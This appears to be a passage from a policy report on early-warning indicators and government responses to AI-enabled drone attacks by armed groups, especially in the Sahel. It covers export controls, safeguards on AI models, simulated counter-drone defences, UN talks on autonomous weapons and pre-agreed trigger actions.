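| Actors | Drones that a group has bought but not used | Customs records, sellers, seizures | No public estimate | Enough for a year at its usual rate |
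| Defences | Attacks in which defenders used counter-drone equipment | Lyammouri and Milnes | Ten of 245 in the Sahel | Under a quarter, which is already the case |
| Defences | Share of a group's drones lost to jamming | Military reports, recovered drones | No public series | Half, for three months |

Four of the eight indicators have no current reading. One of these, the novice trial, is probably the most informative of the eight, because it measures availability directly and no armed group can hide the result. A government could fund a trial for far less than it spends on counter-drone equipment.

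The two defence indicators have to be read together. Wider use of counter-drone equipment may make attacks less successful at first, but heavy losses to jamming would be an early sign that groups will want autonomy or fibre-optic cable.

Several indicators can also move for the same reason. One good open-weight model from a Chinese company could shorten the lag, raise the simulation score and help the novice teams, so those three changes would be closer to one piece of evidence than to three. An attempt by an armed group is more independent evidence, so a change in both the integration and actor groups should move a forecast more than two changes in the same group.

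### False alarms

When an event is unlikely, even a fairly good sign produces mostly false alarms, as in the worked example, where 18 of the 24 alarms were false. If a government waits for two independent signs, only half of its alarms are false, but it misses more than six in ten real cases, compared with four in ten if it acts on one. One sign is enough to justify an extra laboratory test, since a false alarm there does little harm, but a ban on selling drones would need much more evidence.

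Loose wording also causes false alarms, and a monitor who counted loosely worded statements would be measuring how journalists use words. ADF's unsupported claim that terrorists have used AI-powered drones shouldn't count as a sign until someone identifies a specific attack. The same article, from May 2026, said swarms were still out of reach of both extremists and militaries, although other writers had used the word "swarm" for the attack on Gao two months earlier.

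Preparation is also easy to confuse with ordinary business. In November 2021, Somali security forces seized six long-endurance drones that a former member of parliament had reportedly imported, supposedly for farming. The forces suspected another purpose, but farmers do use drones, and the purpose can't be determined from a purchase record alone.

Recording scouting flights separately from attacks reduces this kind of confusion. Of the 16 drone incidents that ACLED attributed to ISWAP from 2024 to early 2026, ten were attacks and six were reconnaissance or surveillance. Scouting flights by a new group are a useful early sign, as they were with Islamic State, but they add little when a group already attacks with drones.

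### Secrecy and the limits of watching

Armed groups hide their preparations, and the public record may be as much as eighteen months behind a group's most ambitious project. An intelligence service may also have found an autonomous drone and told nobody, so forecasters outside government should be cautious about reading much into the lack of a public case. Officials may give secret reports too much weight because they are secret, or count one informant's claim twice because two allies passed it on.

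Publishing an indicator can also make it less useful. If a government announces that it watches for large drone orders, a careful group will place small ones. Test results don't have this weakness, because an armed group can't change how well an open-weight model performs in a laboratory. So it is reasonable to publish the component and integration readings in full and keep some of the actor readings private.

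Some of the best signs can't be observed in practice. Nobody can see what a person does with an open-weight model on a private computer without searching it. Test flights in northern Mali take place where the government has little control and few journalists can travel. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage wrote in early 2025 that even in the United States, the authorities lacked clear legal power to use certain technologies just to detect drones that threatened critical infrastructure. The law they described was partly meant to protect privacy.

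Mass monitoring of hobbyists would be a poor source of early warning. Suppose a country has a million drone hobbyists, ten of whom are planning an attack, and a screening program correctly classifies 99 per cent of the plotters and 99 per cent of everyone else. It would flag nearly all the plotters, but also about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of those flagged would be a plotter. A real program would probably be less accurate, and the monitoring would lead many people to stop sharing harmless work.

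A government can learn much of what it needs without collecting builders' names. Researchers could sample public robotics projects twice a year and record what the machines did, how much help the builders needed and how often the machines failed. This would provide the missing count of demonstrations that led to nothing and show whether ordinary people were finding it easier to integrate the components.

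## What could governments do with a warning?

A warning helps only if a government can act on it before the attack. Most useful measures take years, while the AI models that make commodity machines easier to build spread within months. Governments therefore need to pass laws and sign contracts early, and leave only the quick steps for after the warning.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner proposed treating the delay between a capability's first appearance in a leading AI model and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer". During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

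The argument depends on the falling cost of matching any given level of AI performance. A government can keep track of the few companies at the frontier, but to restrict a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, it has to watch more people every year. Toner imagines a world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium.

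Toner was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models away from malicious users indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building in safeguards. Toner accepts limited versions of these measures to gain time. A government can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, or by forecasting the capability earlier so that preparation starts sooner.

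Toner's examples are hacking and biological weapons. For autonomous machines, part of the buffer is already gone, because vision models and autopilots have been free for years. The rest is the time an armed group needs to integrate them, or to decide that doing so is worthwhile. About three years ago, the makers of a Ukrainian drone said they had used its autonomous mode. Governments have had notice since then, and nobody knows how much longer governments have.

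Toner concedes that a buffer may be too short. For example, someone might find a technique that suddenly makes openly released models much more capable. That would leave almost no time to prepare, because attackers would already have the weights.

### Which measures fit into the buffer?

A few dated cases show how long different measures take:

| Measure | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI's no-fly zones over Iraq and Syria | First drone bombings, November 2016 | April 2017 | 5 months |
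| Better counter-drone protection under Replicator 2, a fast-track Pentagon programme | Approval of funding | Equipment in the field | 24 months (target) |
| A new protocol to the UN's conventional weapons convention, on unexploded munitions | Adoption, November 2003 | Entry into force, November 2006 | 3 years |
| US rule that drones must broadcast their identity | Proposal, December 2019 | Full enforcement, March 2024 | Over 4 years |

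Open-weight models are about four months behind closed ones, so a government that started preparing on the day a closed model showed a new skill would have time for little more than a software update. Once soldiers had a detector, they could probably learn to operate it fairly quickly, in about the time the FLA's first pilots took to learn to fly.

The four-month figure is too short for a complete machine, since a group needs much longer to integrate the components than to download a model. If the whole process took two years, a government could buy equipment in time but still couldn't pass and enforce a new law.

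### Avoidance, defence and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Most AI policy tries to change the first two steps. Societal adaptation takes those as given and tries to change the other three, through avoidance, defence and remedy.

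The paper applies its categories of avoidance, defence and remedy to elections, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, but they also fit drones well. Avoidance makes an attack harder to prepare or more likely to lead to prison. Defence stops the drone from reaching people. Remedy covers the response to damage, such as surgery for the wounded and spare parts for a power station. It deserves more attention than it gets in debates about drones, because a hospital can treat shrapnel wounds whether a pilot or software chose the target.

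Bernardi and colleagues note that adaptation usually takes deliberate effort. Pedestrian deaths in Britain, for example, fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, not only because people took more care.

### Controls on sales and exports

Russell wants makers of civilian drones to check who their customers are and governments to look for anyone gathering components in bulk. He cites two precedents: American limits on how much uranium a person may hold, and the international checks that keep industrial chemicals out of weapons. Drones are harder to control because millions of people have ordinary uses for them.

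The evidence that such controls work is thin. Sanctions did not keep commercial electronics out of Russian drones. China, which makes most of the world's consumer drones, began controlling exports of some models and parts in September 2023, the month of the first documented strike in the Sahel. Attacks there have multiplied since. That isn't a fair test of export controls, because China's did not cover every consumer drone and smugglers supply much of the region. ADF blames porous borders and weak import controls for terrorist groups' easy access to drones.

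Governments could still reasonably try to restrict supply. If Lyammouri and Milnes are right that a lack of drones limits the Sahelian groups more than a lack of skill does, a control that cut supply by a quarter might prevent many attacks, even though every group could get some drones.

Restricting drones would burden farmers, surveyors and rescue teams more than most. An import ban would hurt them most in poor countries, where they may have no other aircraft. Checking only bulk orders would affect almost none of them, but it would miss a group that buys a few drones at a time.

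### Identification and built-in limits

With remote identification, a drone broadcasts its identity and position as it flies. Someone planning an attack has good reason not to comply, so the main benefit is that police can quickly rule out lawful flights. If nine in ten of the 2,845 drones over American football stadiums in 2023 had broadcast their identity, about 285 would have remained unidentified. The American system also broadcasts the pilot's location to anyone nearby with a suitable phone, so some hobbyists fear harassment.

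Manufacturers can also write software that blocks flights in certain places. This is the fastest measure in the table, but its effect in Iraq and Syria is unclear, and it depends on a company's goodwill. In January 2025 DJI stopped blocking flights over most restricted areas in the United States and began showing pilots warnings instead. No manufacturer can impose such a limit on every user of an open autopilot. A strict limit can also stop a rescue team from flying in a restricted area when it needs to.

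Russell also suggests that makers of remotely piloted weapons could design them so that a software change alone would not make them autonomous. That would help with stolen or donated military drones, but not with machines that a group builds from commodity components.

### Safeguards on AI models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests and ban users, as Anthropic did with the Russian team working on swarm software. Bernardi and colleagues warn that once a model's weights are public, a small team can often remove the safeguards cheaply. Weights can also become public unintentionally, as when Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company began sharing it with researchers on request.

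"Unlearning", in which developers try to remove particular knowledge from a model, is harder to undo than some other safeguards, but it is a poor fit for drones. A developer can try to remove knowledge of dangerous viruses and keep most of a model's value, though Bernardi and colleagues point out that even this may hinder students and scientists. A commodity weapon relies on programming, navigation and object recognition, and a model without those skills would be useless to most robot builders.

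Delaying the release of the strongest models is more realistic than trying to make released ones safe. Toner already sees value in the usual delay between a private model and its open equivalent. A longer delay would give defenders more time, but it would also make small companies and researchers wait, and it would not affect the vision models that are already freely available.

### Following the purchases

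Investigators can look for networks that buy drones for armed groups, and doing so doesn't restrict anyone else. Islamic State's orders were conspicuous, which suggests that its purchasing networks could be found, but its bombing campaign went ahead even after arrests had disrupted one of them.

People outside the intelligence services hold most of the useful information. The allAfrica version of ISS Africa's *Drones as weapons*, which discusses how African governments could anticipate the risk, recommends aviation authorities and private drone associations as sources. Hobbyists may stop cooperating if they think the government is treating them as suspects, so a voluntary hotline for sellers is probably a better start than a compulsory list of customers. Milnes and Lyammouri (2025) conclude that closing the gaps in the Sahel requires coordination and creativity as much as hardware.

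### Simulating defences in the Sahel

Defenders used counter-drone equipment in only ten of the 245 recorded incidents in the Sahel, so real attacks there offer little evidence of how well it works. Lyammouri and Milnes therefore simulated a year of attacks on one site, basing the frequency and mix of attacks on the record. For each attack, the simulation calculates whether defenders notice the drone in time, whether they stop it and how much damage follows.

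The simulations covered four kinds of site with five levels of defence, against today's threat and a heavier one projected for a year later. Each of these 40 combinations ran for 10,000 simulated years, then again with each of three kinds of smoke screen, for a total of 1.6 million years.

The best value came from an integrated system, which combines detection with several ways of stopping a drone. It cut expected losses by 48 to 89 per cent, depending on the site:

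| Site | Expected yearly loss, undefended | With an integrated system |
|---|---|---|
| Military base | 21 deaths | About 3 deaths |
| Gold mine | $30 million | $3.3 million |
| Pipeline | $625 million | $323 million |
| Capital-city airport | About 3 days closed | About half a day closed |

The integrated system costs $2 million to install at a mine and $400,000 a year to run, or about $4 million over five years. If a military base pays the same, the system would cost roughly $45,000 per life saved, which is very cheap. But a country with 500 sites to protect would need $2 billion over those five years.

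Both ends of the 48 to 89 per cent range are less reliable than they appear. The 89 per cent figure comes from mines, and nobody has documented a direct drone strike on a mine in the Sahel. The 48 per cent figure comes from pipelines, where the recorded attackers placed explosives by hand. The estimate for military bases, a cut of about 86 per cent, is based on much more evidence about attackers but hardly any about defenders. A real air-defence system fired in only one recorded case, at Gao, where it stopped most of the first wave and failed against the second.

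The model has 386 inputs, and 87 of them are estimates within a range. Lyammouri and Milnes varied each of these estimates to see which changed the results. The attack rate mattered most. The number of fighters who arrive on the ground came second, because counter-drone equipment doesn't stop them. Lyammouri and Milnes also assume that a site has spare parts, reliable power and trained maintainers, which is optimistic for a remote post in northern Mali.

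The gains also shrink as attackers improve. After a year of projected growth in the threat, a base with an integrated system would still lose about 68 per cent less than an undefended base does today, but a pipeline operator with the same system would lose as much as an undefended one does today. The simulated attackers are human pilots, so the results are only a rough guide to defence against machines that choose their own targets.

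One of the cheapest measures, which governments can start almost immediately, is to give soldiers smoke grenades and train them to use smoke. The grenades cost as little as $25 each, and the measure cut expected casualties by 17 to 25 per cent at every level of equipment. Lyammouri and Milnes found no case in the region of a defender trying smoke against a drone.

Governments may also find it hard to keep funding a successful defence. At a base with an integrated system, 86 simulated years in 100 pass without a death, so several such years in a row are normal and don't mean that the danger has gone, though a finance ministry could easily conclude that they do.

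### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. At the convention's Review Conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

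Most of the countries taking part wanted a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Farge (2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and that the final text leaves open whether any future measures will be binding.

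*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text got weaker overnight. At about two in the morning, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies reported the same outcome. The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the outcome a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks.

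Earlier steps had been modest too. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported in September that negotiators had agreed a text in the preparatory talks, which Løvold calls heavily watered down. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that 163 states have supported a resolution in the UN General Assembly, which doesn't need consensus, but such resolutions aren't binding. Some observers and former military officials told Farge that states should consider a process outside the convention. Governments negotiated treaties this way on landmines in the 1990s and cluster munitions in 2008, but several of the largest military powers never joined either one.

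UN work on terrorists' drones is separate and less controversial. In 2017 the Security Council condemned the supply of drones and their components to terrorists, and in December 2023 its Counter-Terrorism Committee adopted the voluntary Abu Dhabi Guiding Principles. The Berlin Memorandum comes from the Global Counterterrorism Forum, a group of governments outside the UN. ISS Africa reports that it contains more than two dozen recommendations, including that states add drones to their routine risk assessments. Its other recommendations include sharing information, planning for crises and checking how vulnerable energy and communications networks are. Governments can do all of this before any warning, with almost no burden on lawful drone users.

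### What could a treaty do about armed groups?

A treaty could help most with weapons that states make. It could bar governments from selling or giving autonomous weapons to armed groups, which would cover cases like Iran's supply of drones to the Houthis if the supplier joined and complied. If armies limited their own use of autonomous weapons, armed groups would also have fewer examples to copy and less military software to steal.

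A treaty would do little to stop people building weapons from commodity components. States could agree to make home-made autonomous weapons a crime, as a 2004 Security Council resolution already requires them to do for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. But most people who would build such a machine already plan to commit murder, so a new offence would mainly help police arrest them earlier. International law already forbids armed groups from attacking civilians, but many do so anyway.

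Timing is another weakness. If states adopted a binding protocol at the end of 2028 and it took as long to enter into force as the protocol on unexploded munitions did, it would apply from late 2031, just as the period covered by the forecasting question ends.

### Actions agreed in advance

A government can save time by committing in advance to a specific action if an indicator reaches a set level. People in AI policy call this an if-then commitment. Officials then don't have to argue about whether the evidence is good enough when they have the least time to do so. The government can also prepare measures that would take too long to arrange after a warning. A parliament can pass a law that takes effect only if the indicator reaches the set level, and a ministry can negotiate a contract that lets it order equipment later at a fixed price.

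The right level depends on what the action costs. Acting makes sense when

> chance that the threshold is near × loss prevented if it is > cost of acting

In the earlier worked example, the chance was 10 per cent before any sign, 25 per cent after one and 50 per cent after two. An action is therefore worth taking before any sign if it would prevent losses of more than ten times its cost, after one sign if it would prevent more than four times its cost, and after two if it would prevent more than twice its cost. Smoke grenades probably meet the tenfold threshold, and a ban on selling drones almost certainly doesn't.

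Several actors could be responsible for acting on a trigger. A base commander is the obvious choice for local defences, and Lyammouri and Milnes advise each site to track its own attack rate and reconsider its defences as the rate changes. But they don't set a rate that would force a decision, so a commander could keep putting it off. An AI company could promise to withhold a model's weights if the model passed a flight test, but this would achieve little if a competitor published a similar model the next week. The CCW is badly suited to the job because any one of its 128 parties could block a decision.

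For national measures, it is better for one body to measure capability and another to decide how to respond. A technical body could run the trials of novice teams suggested in the indicator table and publish the results. If half the teams succeeded, the responsible minister would have 30 days to activate the agreed measures or explain to parliament why not. Any restriction on lawful users should expire after a year unless parliament renews it, because a false alarm is quite likely.

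### Restrict the components or defend the targets?

Russell would restrict the physical machines. Toner argues that controls on any fixed capability get more intrusive and less effective as that capability becomes cheaper, which counts against Russell's approach. Allen argues that African governments will need layered defences now that drones are so easy to get.

Toner's argument is about AI models, and it is weaker for hardware, which gets cheaper much more slowly. Controls on machines should therefore stay effective much longer than controls on models. But the world already makes about 16 million drones a year, so a regulator is unlikely to notice the 25 needed for an attack like the one at Gao, though it might notice 10,000.

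Russell accepts much of this. He sees no obvious way to stop people from making small numbers of home-made autonomous weapons, and proposes controls mainly to prevent very large numbers. So his disagreement with those who favour defence is partly about what size of attack to worry about.

Defence is also hard to scale, because its cost grows with the number of places to protect. A government that can afford $4 million for an airbase can't spend that on every market and bus station. Restrictions on bulk purchases cost about the same however many places there are to attack. Against small attacks, the best use of money is probably to defend the most likely targets and prepare hospitals everywhere else. Monitoring bulk purchases is worthwhile against very large attacks, because few defences could cope with thousands of machines at once.
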